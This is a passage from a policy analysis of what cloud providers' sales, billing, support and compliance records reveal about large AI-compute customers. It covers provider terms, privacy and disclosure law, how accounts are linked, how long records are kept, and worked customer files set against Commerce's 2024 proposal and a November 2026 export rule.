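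The military intelligence unit in this case was probably harder to investigate than an ordinary AI company would be, because it has legal powers to keep secrets, while most AI developers like to talk about their models. But Microsoft had more to work with than most providers would: a law firm, outside technical experts, six weeks, access to employees' email and detailed allegations to test. A compliance employee with a list of 500 large customers would have none of these and would mostly have to rely on what the account team had chosen to write down.

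### Why the notes are uneven

Account managers write notes to help them sell. If a customer mentions that its new model will screen job applicants, a manager may record "HR project, needs 1,000 chips by May" because the number and date affect the sales forecast. Another manager might write two pages about the same meeting. When either one leaves, the next manager has only what is in the file.

Support tickets have a different bias, because customers with skilled engineers open fewer of them. Meta reported that its training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, but that engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. Meta ran that job on its own machines, but a cloud customer with similar software could train a very large model and leave only a few tickets, mostly about broken hardware, so the provider would learn little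 from them about one of its most capable customers.

The account team also has an interest in the sale. Salespeople commonly earn commission or have targets, so asking an awkward question about a customer's purpose can cost them money. In the Azure case, according to +972 Magazine, internal documents from 2023 put the expected revenue from Unit 8200 at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years and described the partnership as "an incredibly powerful brand moment". This doesn't show that anyone hid what they knew, but it is a reason not to let the account manager alone decide whether a customer's stated purpose is good enough.

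Accurate notes also go out of date. The account team may not update the purpose a customer gave in 2024 until the customer wants to buy something else.

### The marks for purpose and safety practices

Stated purpose can be marked "held but unchecked" if there is a clear note of what the customer says the computing is for. A phrase like "sensitive workloads" should not count, since it doesn't describe a use.

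Account notes can also supply information missing from the usage records. If a retailer has told its solutions architect that a cluster will run product recommendations, the provider has the customer's statement that the workload is a commercial recommender system. The provider would still have to check that statement before relying on the exception in the November 2026 rule.

Safety and security practices need several marks. Providers run automated checks on customers' accounts for common mistakes, such as letting administrators log in with only a password or leaving storage open to anyone on the internet. The provider measures these things itself, so the results are held and checked. The checks cover only security that depends on cloud settings, so a developer could pass all of them and still let an employee leave with a copy of its model on a laptop.

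Provider staff see even less of a customer's tests of what a model can do. They may hear about the tests if the customer needs extra chips to run them, but they don't ask for the method or the results in any ordinary form or ticket.

| Item and fact | Mark | When the provider refreshes it |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Purpose described to the account team | Held but unchecked if somebody wrote it down clearly, otherwise missing | When the customer plans another purchase, if staff ask again |
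| 8. Reason given in a request for more chips | Held but unchecked if the form or staff asked for one, otherwise missing | With each request |
| 12. Security settings on the customer's cloud account | Held and checked for the settings that the provider's automated checks cover | Continuously or whenever the checks run |
| 12. Other security practices | Held but unchecked if the customer described them in an architecture review, otherwise missing | At the next review, if there is one |
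| 12. How the customer protects copies of its model outside the provider's cloud | Missing | Never |
| 12. How the customer tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the results | Missing, unless the customer has mentioned them to staff | Never |

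## Whether the records may be combined and used

A support ticket is useful for due diligence only if compliance staff can find it and are allowed to use it. The invented ticket from Brackwater AI would be stored in the support department's system under an account number. The employee who screens Brackwater's name against sanctions lists may not know that number, may not have permission to open the ticket, or may look for it after the provider has deleted it. A reviewer therefore has to ask about permission, matching and retention in addition to assigning the four marks.

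### What the providers' terms allow

Cloud contracts separate a customer's content (the code, data and models it puts on the provider's machines) from the provider's records about the account. Under its standard agreement, AWS may use content only as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. AWS may use account information for the purposes in its privacy notice, which does not apply to content.

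AWS also has some contractual grounds for asking questions. Customers promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a list of restricted parties, such as the Entity List. They also agree not to resell the services. AWS's *Service Terms* require them to supply information related to their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify their compliance. AWS could therefore probably ask a large customer whether it sublets its chips, and perhaps who its owners are, though the terms don't show that AWS routinely asks.

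Google puts its account records in a category called Service Data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice* (effective April 2026) lists five kinds:

- account information, such as names, contact details and job titles
- charges and payments
- the settings a customer has chosen
- technical details of use, including IP addresses and crash reports
- communications with Google, such as requests for support

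Google may use Service Data to check a customer's credit, send bills, fix faults, detect fraud and abuse, and meet legal obligations. It may also combine the data with information from its other products. These purposes are broad enough to cover much due diligence. However, Google's usual list of purposes does not apply to some customers, who have signed an addendum that makes them responsible for deciding how their Service Data is used. Compliance staff would need to know who these customers are.

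The notice covers only personal information. A company's chip-hour total is not personal information, so Google's contract with the customer is a better guide to how Google may use that figure.

Microsoft's written terms are narrower. The January 2024 version of its data protection addendum separates "Customer Data" from "Professional Services Data", which includes what customers send to technical support. Microsoft may use both to provide its services. For its own business, it may only calculate statistics, without reading the content, for a short list of purposes such as billing, account management, capacity planning and financial reporting. The list does not include due diligence on the customer, so a Microsoft compliance employee would need another justification, such as a legal requirement, to read the launch script attached to a support ticket.

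Usage data can also be commercially sensitive, because large cloud providers build AI models that compete with their customers' models. In the terms for a Chinese region, Amazon Web Services promises not to use data about an identifiable account's usage to compete with that customer. It keeps the right to improve its services using information about how customers use them.

### Voluntary and required checks

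A provider has a firmer basis for a legally required check than for a voluntary one, because providers' terms generally make an exception for legal compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires due diligence on who owns or controls the customers of overseas data centers. A provider can cite that requirement when it combines sales and billing records for a customer in Malaysia. Export controls generally did not cover such rentals before November 2026, so a provider that investigated the same customer in 2025 did so mostly by choice.

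For a customer renting chips in Virginia, the provider still has to rely mainly on its own terms. Google's stated purposes include protecting the public from abuse and security risks, which could cover investigating an account that seems to belong to hackers. They seem less likely to cover routine estimates of every large customer's training runs when nobody suspects anything.

A legal duty doesn't automatically let a provider open a customer's files either. AWS's exception covers only what is "necessary" to comply. Suppose AWS has to find out whether a Chinese retailer's chips run a commercial recommender system, which the November rule exempts. AWS could ask the retailer for evidence and treat the exemption as unavailable if it received none. Inspecting the retailer's model would therefore be hard to justify as necessary.

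Providers can also change their terms. AWS may revise its standard agreement by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the service. A customer with a negotiated contract may have more protection, and one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars can threaten to leave. If the checks are voluntary, the customer's objections may therefore matter more than the contract's current wording.

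### Records about named people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people but not companies. It does not cover a company's name, registration number or chip-hours, but it usually covers a finance contact's email address or the IP address an engineer logs in from. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though California's privacy law has covered business contacts since 2023.

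Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. In a clause quoted on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Google lists legal obligations as one basis, with responding to government requests and keeping required records as examples. But a legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member state law. AWS's Luxembourg subsidiary can therefore rely on EU sanctions law to screen a director's name against the EU list, but it can't use legal obligation as its basis for looking into the same director's links to China to comply with an American export rule.

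For the American rule, the subsidiary would probably rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to show that it has a genuine reason for the check, that it needs the data, and that the director's interests do not outweigh that reason. It could make a good case for recording the names of the people who control a company renting thousands of chips. The case is weaker for recording every board member's home address and identity number, which Egan and Heim's version of the check includes.

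The GDPR also generally allows a provider to reuse personal data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents, or a suitable law provides for the new use. A provider that collected login addresses to detect break-ins would find it much harder to justify using them to work out which engineers live in China. If the provider gets a director's details from a credit agency, it must normally tell the director within a month, which makes a discreet investigation difficult.

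These limits affect some of the twelve items more than others. A provider can match accounts by company number and add up their chips with almost no personal data. Information about directors and beneficial owners is personal data, so using it requires the most justification under the GDPR, and providers mostly lack this information.

### Giving the records to a government

American law treats a provider's own use of its records differently from disclosure to the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering communications or remote computing to the public may disclose, but it doesn't stop a provider's compliance staff from reading its billing records.

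Under the act, a provider normally may not give customer records to an American government agency without the legal process required for that kind of record. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argued that the reports on AI training that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would conflict with the act.

| Record | What the agency normally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, session times and IP addresses | A subpoena |
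| Other customer records, such as the number of operations in a training run | A court order |
| The content of a customer's communications and stored files | A warrant |

To get the court order, the government must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Commerce could not use such orders to collect routine reports on every large training run. An official may therefore find it easier to get a customer's payment details than the total number of computing operations it ran, even though the total contains no information about any individual.

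BSA had an interest in finding a conflict, because its members would have had to file the reports. Commerce never finished the rule, so no court has ruled on the argument. The act also has exceptions, including one for customers who consent, but BSA thought none suited the proposal. A provider could, however, write consent into its negotiated contracts with a few hundred high-compute customers. Consent may also solve much of the problem under the November 2026 rule, because a customer whose provider needs a license to serve it has a good reason to let the provider name it in the application.

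BSA suggested that customers report their own computing to the government and that providers only check that they have done so. This would avoid most disclosures by providers, but the government would depend on customers' figures, which are easier to falsify than providers' meter readings.

The act is more permissive about disclosure to private companies. A provider may give customer records other than content to anyone who is not a government agency, so the act would not prevent AWS and Google from comparing their customer lists. The companies' own privacy terms, the GDPR and antitrust law might prevent it.

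### One customer, many accounts

Even with permission, staff have to work out which records belong to the same customer. AWS generally allows one account per email address, so a company with five addresses can open five accounts. Companies often open several accounts for good reasons, such as keeping experiments away from a live product or giving each team its own budget. Subsidiaries may sign separate contracts, a newly acquired company brings its existing accounts with it, and a reseller may set up another account for the same group without knowing about the others.

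Legal definitions can split a group further. The Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal defined a customer as the person or entity that contracts with the provider. Under that definition, five subsidiaries, each with its own contract, would have been five customers. The November 2026 rule instead looks through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent.

A provider's departments also tend to organize their files differently. Sales staff usually want to see the whole corporate group, while finance needs the legal entity that owes the money. Compliance staff search by name, and engineers work with account numbers. The hyperscalers do not publish how they connect these systems. In the case behind its 2023 sanctions settlement, Microsoft had kept related details in separate databases, which is a reason not to assume that the hyperscalers connect their systems well.

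Billing is the easiest way to connect accounts. A company can usually put many accounts under one paying account, which gives it a single invoice and lets it share volume discounts. The provider then knows that the accounts belong together because the customer has linked them. A group that wants to stay unnoticed can pay for its accounts separately, but it loses the shared discounts.

Staff can also look for shared tax numbers, bank accounts, email domains or credit agency numbers, but each can mislead. If a reseller pays for 300 unrelated clients from one bank account, matching by payer would merge all 300 into one customer.

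Suppose a group called Northlake has its headquarters in Shenzhen and rents H100 chips at one data center in Malaysia through five accounts. The chips all run at the same time, and each has a TPP of 15,824.

| Account holder | H100s | TPP, millions | How staff could connect it to Northlake | Running total, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake Singapore | 240 | 3.8 | The sales file names the parent | 3.8 |
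| Northlake Games | 200 | 3.2 | It shares an invoice with Northlake Singapore | 7.0 |
| Brightfern | 180 | 2.8 | A credit report shows the parent | 9.8 |
| Velt Robotics | 100 | 1.6 | The account manager noted that Northlake had bought it | 11.4 |
| Coldwell Data, a reseller's client | 160 | 2.5 | Nothing on file, but a company register shows the parent | 13.9 |

Each account is far below the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. Even if staff combined every existing record without error, the total would be 11.4 million, and they could still conclude that Northlake was under the limit. The total would exceed the limit only if they also looked up in a register who owned a reseller's client, a company they had no particular reason to connect with Northlake.

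With the total at 11.4 million, the provider should make that search, because another 39 H100s would cross the threshold. A provider cannot practically trace the owners of every small tenant in a region, but it can do so when the accounts it already knows about are together close to the threshold.

If the rule's threshold covers all relevant customers together, as a cautious provider will assume, staff need to know only that each of the five accounts has an ultimate parent in China or another covered country. They don't have to prove that the accounts belong to one group. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to such customers from the computing they supply to everyone else. That would make the total easier to calculate, but only after the provider had correctly identified each customer's parent.

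### How long the records last

Providers keep some records much longer than others. Google Cloud deletes or anonymizes most types of Service Data within 180 days, but keeps some longer for business reasons. It can keep records for over a year to investigate fraud or abuse, and typically keeps payment records for at least five years. The notice gives no separate period for support tickets.

By long-standing default, AWS and Azure let customers look up the last 90 days of administrative activity, and Google keeps a comparable log for 400 days. These periods do not show how long the providers keep internal copies.

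Sanctions and export laws require companies to keep records for longer. Companies must keep records of transactions covered by US sanctions rules for ten years, up from five before March 2025, and must generally keep export records for five. An ordinary cloud rental may not be covered by either requirement, since it may not involve a sanctioned party or an export. A careful provider would probably still keep screening results that found no match for ten years, because the government now has that long to bring a sanctions case.

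| Records | How long |
|---|---|
| Most Google Service Data | Up to 180 days |
| Google's payment records | Typically at least five years |
| Records required by US export rules | Generally five years |
| Records required by US sanctions rules | Ten years |
| Records under Commerce's 2024 proposal | Two years after the account was closed or last used |
| The same records under BSA's counterproposal | At most 90 days |

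Some kinds of evidence therefore disappear years before others. If Brackwater's provider applied Google's 180-day limit to network data, the last readings from a training run that ended on 30 November 2026 would be gone by 29 May 2027. The provider would still have the invoices in 2031. An investigator could then calculate the maximum number of operations Brackwater could have performed, but would have trouble showing whether it had trained one model or ten.

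BSA opposed the two-year period because stored customer information attracts thieves. It also cited guidance from Commerce's own standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on collecting and keeping only what an organization needs. The risk of theft is real, but 90 days is very short for an investigation, since a hacked company may take longer than that to notice the break-in.

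A provider could reduce the conflict by keeping its conclusions longer than its raw data. For a large customer, it could record the peak TPP, the ceiling on total operations and the method it used, then delete the second-by-second readings. A later reviewer could not repeat the measurement, but would know what the provider had found and when.

### Useful checks or surveillance

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can make useful checks without opening a customer's code or data. Under their proposal, regulators could see high-level figures on request, but the detailed records would stay confidential unless an enforcement case or court proceeding required them. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers. Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of Azure gives their argument some support, because investigators answered part of their question from business records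 without opening the customer's stored files.

The opposing concern is that a company gives its supplier information to get a service, and the supplier then uses that information to watch the company on a government's behalf. Avoiding content does not fully address this concern. Heim and colleagues concede in a footnote that some technical data could expose details of what a customer is working on, and the classifiers discussed earlier show how much power and memory readings can reveal. As classifiers improve, a promise not to read content will protect customers less. Even the end date of a training run would be valuable to an AI developer's rivals.

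Heim and colleagues compare their scheme to laws that make telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' activities. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required such records, partly because it covered practically everyone who used a phone or the internet, whether or not anything linked them to a crime. A scheme limited to the few hundred companies that rent the most chips is therefore much easier to defend than the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer.

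BSA also warned that collecting broad information from American providers would reduce trust in them and weaken US objections when other governments make similar demands. Its concern is partly commercial, because its members sell cloud services abroad, but the second point holds regardless of who makes it. If Commerce can require AWS to report on a French customer's training runs, the US government will find it harder to object when the Chinese government asks a Chinese provider about an American customer.

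Much depends on how easily officials could widen the scheme later. Under the 2024 proposal, after a report on a training run, Commerce could have asked the provider for more information on any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BSA called that power vague and overbroad, and no other part of the proposal better supports the fear of surveillance. Officials could do the narrower job with a fixed list of facts, a high threshold for which customers are covered, and a deadline for providers to delete the data.

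## Three worked customer files and the cost of filling the gaps

The records in a customer's file vary widely in quality, so it helps to mark all twelve items for the same customer. The three customers below are invented, and all rent from the same hyperscaler. To keep the comparison simple, we assume the provider's terms let its staff use every record and nobody has deleted any yet.

- A bank listed in New York has signed a five-year contract to spend $500 million. It keeps its payment systems and customer records in the provider's Virginia data centers. It rents only 64 H100 chips, for a model that spots fraudulent payments.
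- A private AI developer in California has signed directly for 16,000 H100s in Ohio and pays by invoice. It also rents chips from two other hyperscalers.
- The Singapore subsidiary of a foreign group has rented 1,000 H100s in Singapore since August 2026. It buys through a local reseller, which opened a separate account for it and gave the provider its name and address.

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bank's AI chips cost about $1.7 million a year, out of an average commitment of $100 million. The developer's chips cost about $420 million a year and the subsidiary's about $26 million.

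The provider's finance department bought credit reports on the bank and the developer, which showed that neither has a parent company. It did not buy one on the subsidiary, because the reseller, not the subsidiary, owes the money.

| Item and fact | Bank | AI developer | Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered name and address | Held and checked | Held and checked | Held but unchecked |
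| 2. Full list of directors and senior managers | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 3. Ultimate parent and its headquarters | Held and checked | Held and checked | Missing |
| 3. People who own at least 25 percent | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 4. Who pays the customer's bills | Held and checked | Held and checked | Missing |
| 4. Origin of the customer's capital | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 5. Whether the customer is on the SDN List | Held and checked | Held and checked | Held but unchecked |
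| 6. IP addresses and times of access | Held and checked | Held and checked | Held and checked |
| 7. Number of chips and hours | Held and checked | Held and checked | Held and checked |
| 7. Whether one training run here passed 10²⁶ operations | Can be worked out | Missing | Can be worked out |
| 8. Stated purpose | Held but unchecked | Held but unchecked | Missing |
| 9. Whether the chips are mainly training or serving a model | Missing | Can be worked out | Can be worked out |
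| 10. Affiliates and others using the chips | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 11. Compute rented elsewhere | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 12. Security settings on the cloud account | Held and checked | Held and checked | Held and checked |
| 12. Tests of models for dangerous abilities | Missing | Missing | Missing |

### Why the marks differ

The marks differ between customers in seven rows, five of them because the subsidiary buys through a reseller. Finance checked the bank's and the developer's names against credit reports, but the provider has only the reseller's statement of the subsidiary's name. The subsidiary's sanctions result is therefore unchecked too. The provider can see that the reseller paid it, but not who paid the reseller. If the subsidiary explained its project to anyone, it was probably to the reseller's sales staff. Without a credit report, nobody at the provider knows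 who the subsidiary's parent is.

The size of the customer explains the other two rows. If the bank ran its 64 chips at their theoretical maximum speed for all five years, they would perform 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. No training run on those chips could come near 10²⁶. The subsidiary's 1,000 chips could perform at most 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, even with 8-bit numbers. The developer's chips pass 10²⁶ after about 73 days at maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. After that, the provider can't tell from the bill whether the operations went into one model or several.

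The kind of workload, by contrast, is easier to identify when the customer is larger. Thousands of chips working on one model leave a clear pattern in the network and power records, if the provider keeps them. The bank's 64 chips may run several small jobs at once, and the provider has little reason to keep or study detailed readings on them.

### A complete file on the wrong customer

The bank and the developer have the same totals: seven facts held and checked, one held but unchecked, one that staff can work out, and seven missing. A provider that graded its files by counting marks would mistakenly rate the two equally.

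The seven blanks in the bank's file are mostly harmless. An employee could fill three of them in under an hour, because the bank names its directors and largest shareholders in its public filings and publishes audited accounts. The answers would also change very little, since the bank rents about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the November rule's threshold, and has its headquarters in the United States.

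The provider has checked the developer's name, address and payer, which officials could easily find out for themselves. It doesn't know how large the developer's biggest training run was, how many chips the developer rents from the other two clouds or how it tests its models. Egan and Heim hoped these facts would give the government early warning of dangerous capabilities.

The subsidiary has the thinnest file, with only three facts held and checked and nine missing. Nothing in the file indicates where the parent company has its headquarters, and that gap has immediate legal consequences. The subsidiary's 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the November rule's threshold. The control doesn't apply if the parent has its headquarters in Seoul, but if the headquarters is in Shenzhen, the provider needs a license to keep serving the subsidiary, unless the chips run a commercial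 recommender system.

Other parts of the November rule don't settle the question either. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, but excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. An American hyperscaler could probably send chips to its own Singapore data center without a license under that provision, but might still need one because of a single tenant's parent company.

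The provider investigated the customers that owed it money directly. The reseller carries the credit risk for the subsidiary, so the provider lacked its main commercial reason to investigate that company, even though its ownership was hard to see. If the subsidiary had signed directly and asked for an invoice, the provider's finance team would probably have bought a report on it, which would have filled several of the blanks.

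### What it would take to fill the blanks

The provider can fill many of the blanks by asking the customer. It could ask the developer how many operations its largest training run took on all providers' chips combined, which would give the size of the run and some idea of what the developer rents elsewhere. It could ask the subsidiary what its chips are for, and ask both companies how they test their models and which affiliates use their accounts. An account manager could do this by email. The answers would count as "held but unchecked".

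The provider can buy company reports that name directors, parent companies and some owners. Free government lists do not provide enough of this information. When Commerce extended its export restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, Thompson Coburn (2025), a law firm, explained that the government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several agencies' lists, shows these companies only if an agency has listed them by name. The law firm advised businesses to use private screening services or work with someone who has access to them.

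For the Singapore subsidiary, the cheapest first step is an extract from the local company register, which costs a few dollars and names the directors and shareholders. If the shareholder is a company in Seoul or Shenzhen, the provider may have its answer the same day. If it is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the provider will need a commercial report on the whole group or an explanation from the subsidiary.

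The reseller's files contain some facts about the subsidiary, such as who pays the reseller and what the client said it wanted the chips for. The provider would have to change its reseller contracts to get these facts routinely. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies that run internet services, told Commerce that resellers guard their customer information closely because it is valuable. A reseller may fear that if it hands over its clients' contact details, the provider will start selling to them directly.

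A narrower contract clause might avoid most of that conflict. The reseller could promise to report each large client's ultimate parent, headquarters and purpose for the chips, while keeping its own contacts and prices private. In this case the provider already has the client's name, so the reseller would reveal little of commercial value.

Changing these contracts would take time, and in its 2024 proposal the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to give providers up to a year to get their foreign resellers to comply. It guessed that about half of American providers had at least one foreign reseller, and that explaining the rule would take about three weeks of a manager's time. It could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers had that information.

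No single provider can establish how much computing the developer uses in total. It can ask the developer for a figure, but to check the answer it would need the other two hyperscalers' meter readings and a count of any chips the developer owns. A government could collect the readings from all three, or the companies could find a lawful way to compare them. A provider may also be unable to identify the people behind an offshore investment fund.

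### What Commerce assumed in 2024

Commerce was more optimistic about existing records when it proposed its customer identification rule in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it believed many American providers and their foreign resellers "already collect this information from their customers", referring to names, contact details, payment details and IP addresses. A separate passage of the proposal covered beneficial owners, but it did not suggest that providers already had their details.

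Even for the basic list, Commerce had reason to be cautious. In 2021 it asked the industry about current practice, and the companies and groups that answered said providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin thought Commerce's belief might be "a pious hope", given how far the proposed requirements went.

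Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years. The top figure is more than 600 times the bottom one, mainly because Commerce was unsure how many companies the rule would cover and how many accounts each would open. Readers can recalculate the estimates for checking customers from Commerce's assumptions.

| Assumption or result | Low estimate | High estimate |
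|---|---|---|
| Companies running the checks | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check per company each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of checking one account | $38.94 | $38.94 |
| Cost of checking customers each year | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Total cost of the rule each year | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

For the low estimate, Commerce started with a core group of 25 providers and assumed that some already had a suitable program. The totals imply that it assumed five did. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American companies classified as telecommunications resellers, although it conceded that most probably did not resell cloud services.

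Each check was supposed to take an operations manager 20 minutes, at about $118 an hour including benefits and overhead. In that time the manager would collect the customer's details, verify them and keep a record. The 20 minutes was an average for customers as different as a freelancer renting one server and a subsidiary with three layers of owners.

Commerce also lowered its bottom estimate by assuming that only half of the 25 providers would spend time learning about the rule, because it believed many already collected similar information.

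The estimated number of accounts is even harder to defend. In the low estimate, the whole American industry checks 2,000 new accounts a year. A single hyperscaler that lets anyone with a payment card sign up probably opens far more foreign accounts than that. At Commerce's price, checking 200,000 of them a year would cost a company $7.8 million.

In its high estimate, Commerce expected companies to spend $72.8 million a year revising their written identification programs, slightly more than they would spend checking customers.

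Commerce's proposal did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers. Hyperscalers sign many foreign customers through such subsidiaries, so the rule might have missed some of the customers that most needed checking. This gap could have reduced both the cost and the benefit of the rule.

### What the industry said

Some of the industry's objections were about whether the rule would work. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that AWS argued the rule would be ineffective and could push customers toward foreign clouds or less secure machines on their own premises. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that hackers would use false or stolen identities. These objections would apply even if providers already had every fact Commerce wanted.

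BSA said that providers would have to establish which customers were foreign by reading documents in several languages and searching for the owners of every customer, whatever its size or industry. It thought this probably went "far beyond existing company processes". It also said that providers could not see inside a reseller's systems and generally did not know about their customers' cybersecurity practices or breaches.

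The Internet Infrastructure Coalition drew the clearest distinction between collecting a fact and verifying it. It said that providers' sign-up systems collect, at most, the information needed for payments and invoices, and are not designed to examine identity documents. To add that step, a provider would have to hire a verification company and rebuild its sign-up process. One member estimated that this would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. The coalition also said that providers "rarely, if ever" ask about beneficial owners.

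It compared Commerce's $39 per customer with a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish one. Nearly all the banks employed 500 to 3,000 people for this work. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews and benefits when banks think their current methods are slow and expensive.

The cost of bank reviews is also a doubtful guide to what cloud providers' reviews would cost. Banks look for money laundering, which can involve tracing a customer's wealth and judging years of transactions. Voci warned Commerce against comparing the two industries, because banks have international standards for verifying identity and cloud providers have none. The Chamber was criticizing the rule, but the objection applies equally to the coalition's use of bank costs.

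Each price is plausible for some customers. Someone could verify the listed bank in 20 minutes from a credit report and its public filings. The Singapore subsidiary could easily take several days of work if its parent is behind an offshore holding company.

### Whose claims the marks support

Commerce claimed only that many providers collected the information, not that they checked it. For large customers that sign directly, the marks support that claim and show that providers have also verified the name and address, through the credit check. The industry's comments understate this, probably because they were mostly about the many accounts that people open online. The coalition says most of its members are small and medium-sized businesses, so its description of sign-up systems is weaker evidence about how a hyperscaler treats a customer spending $420 million a year.

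| Item | Whose claim fits the marks better |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal identity | Commerce's for customers that sign directly, the industry's for resellers' clients |
| 2. Directors and managers | The industry's, for managers who count as owners because they have substantial control |
| 3. Beneficial owners and ultimate parent | The industry's on owners, though a credit report often shows the parent |
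| 4. Source of funds | Commerce's on payment by direct customers, the industry's on payment through resellers |
| 5. Sanctions and export-list status | Hardly in dispute, because providers already screen names |
| 6. Where users are | Commerce's on IP addresses, BSA's on the addresses where people use the service |
| 7. Amount of compute | Commerce's on total operations, the industry's on a single very large training run |
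| 8. Stated purpose | Outside the proposal |
| 9. Kind of workload | Neither side's in full |
| 10. Sublessees and other end users | The industry's |
| 11. Compute rented elsewhere | Outside the proposal |
| 12. Safety and security practices | The industry's, apart from settings that the provider checks automatically |

Commerce wanted two facts about where users are, and they need separate verdicts. It wanted IP addresses, which providers log anyway, and the address or location from which a customer would use the service. BSA objected to the second request because one customer may connect from dozens of places at once. The marks support BSA's objection, since providers can only infer a location from an IP address.

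A provider that keeps network and power data could probably tell that the developer in the example was training an AI model, unless the developer disguised the work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition therefore overstated its case when it said that providers have no way of knowing when a customer is training one. Its claim that providers would have to rely on customers to report whether a particular model met Commerce's technical definition is stronger, because the developer's bill shows how many operations the developer could have performed, but not what the finished model can do.

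### The cost for large customers only

Suppose the checks cover only high-compute customers, and a hyperscaler has 500 of them. At $4,500 per review, the top of the banks' range, the total is $2.25 million. The developer pays about $48,000 an hour for its chips, so reviewing it would cost less than six minutes' rent. At these prices, the expense is a weak objection for a hyperscaler, although a small provider might still struggle with a $1 million set-up cost.

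Some critics did not rule out a scheme like this. BSA said that know-your-customer requirements could play an important role if the government aimed them at the most capable models, and it suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reports on AI training. Voci wanted Commerce to drop the identification requirement, but asked for tiers based on a provider's size, products and risk if Commerce kept it.

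The argument that customers would leave for foreign clouds is also weaker against the November 2026 rule. The 2024 proposal would have bound only American providers and their resellers, so a foreign competitor could have offered the same service with fewer questions. The new control applies to the chips, so a foreign cloud company that runs Nvidia chips has to find out where its tenants' parent companies are headquartered, just as AWS does. Customers could still avoid the question by moving to a cloud that uses Chinese chips.

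Delay could cost more than the reviews. If a provider held 1,000 chips idle while it investigated a new customer, it would lose about $2.2 million in rent over 31 days and $15 million over 210 days. BSA asked Commerce to let customers use their accounts during the checks, which would be sensible for most customers.

The provider has less time with the Singapore subsidiary, which was already renting the provider's chips when the November rule took effect. If the parent turns out to have its headquarters in China, the provider must have a license by 17 February 2027 to continue the service. A 210-day review that started the day the rule took effect would end in mid-June.
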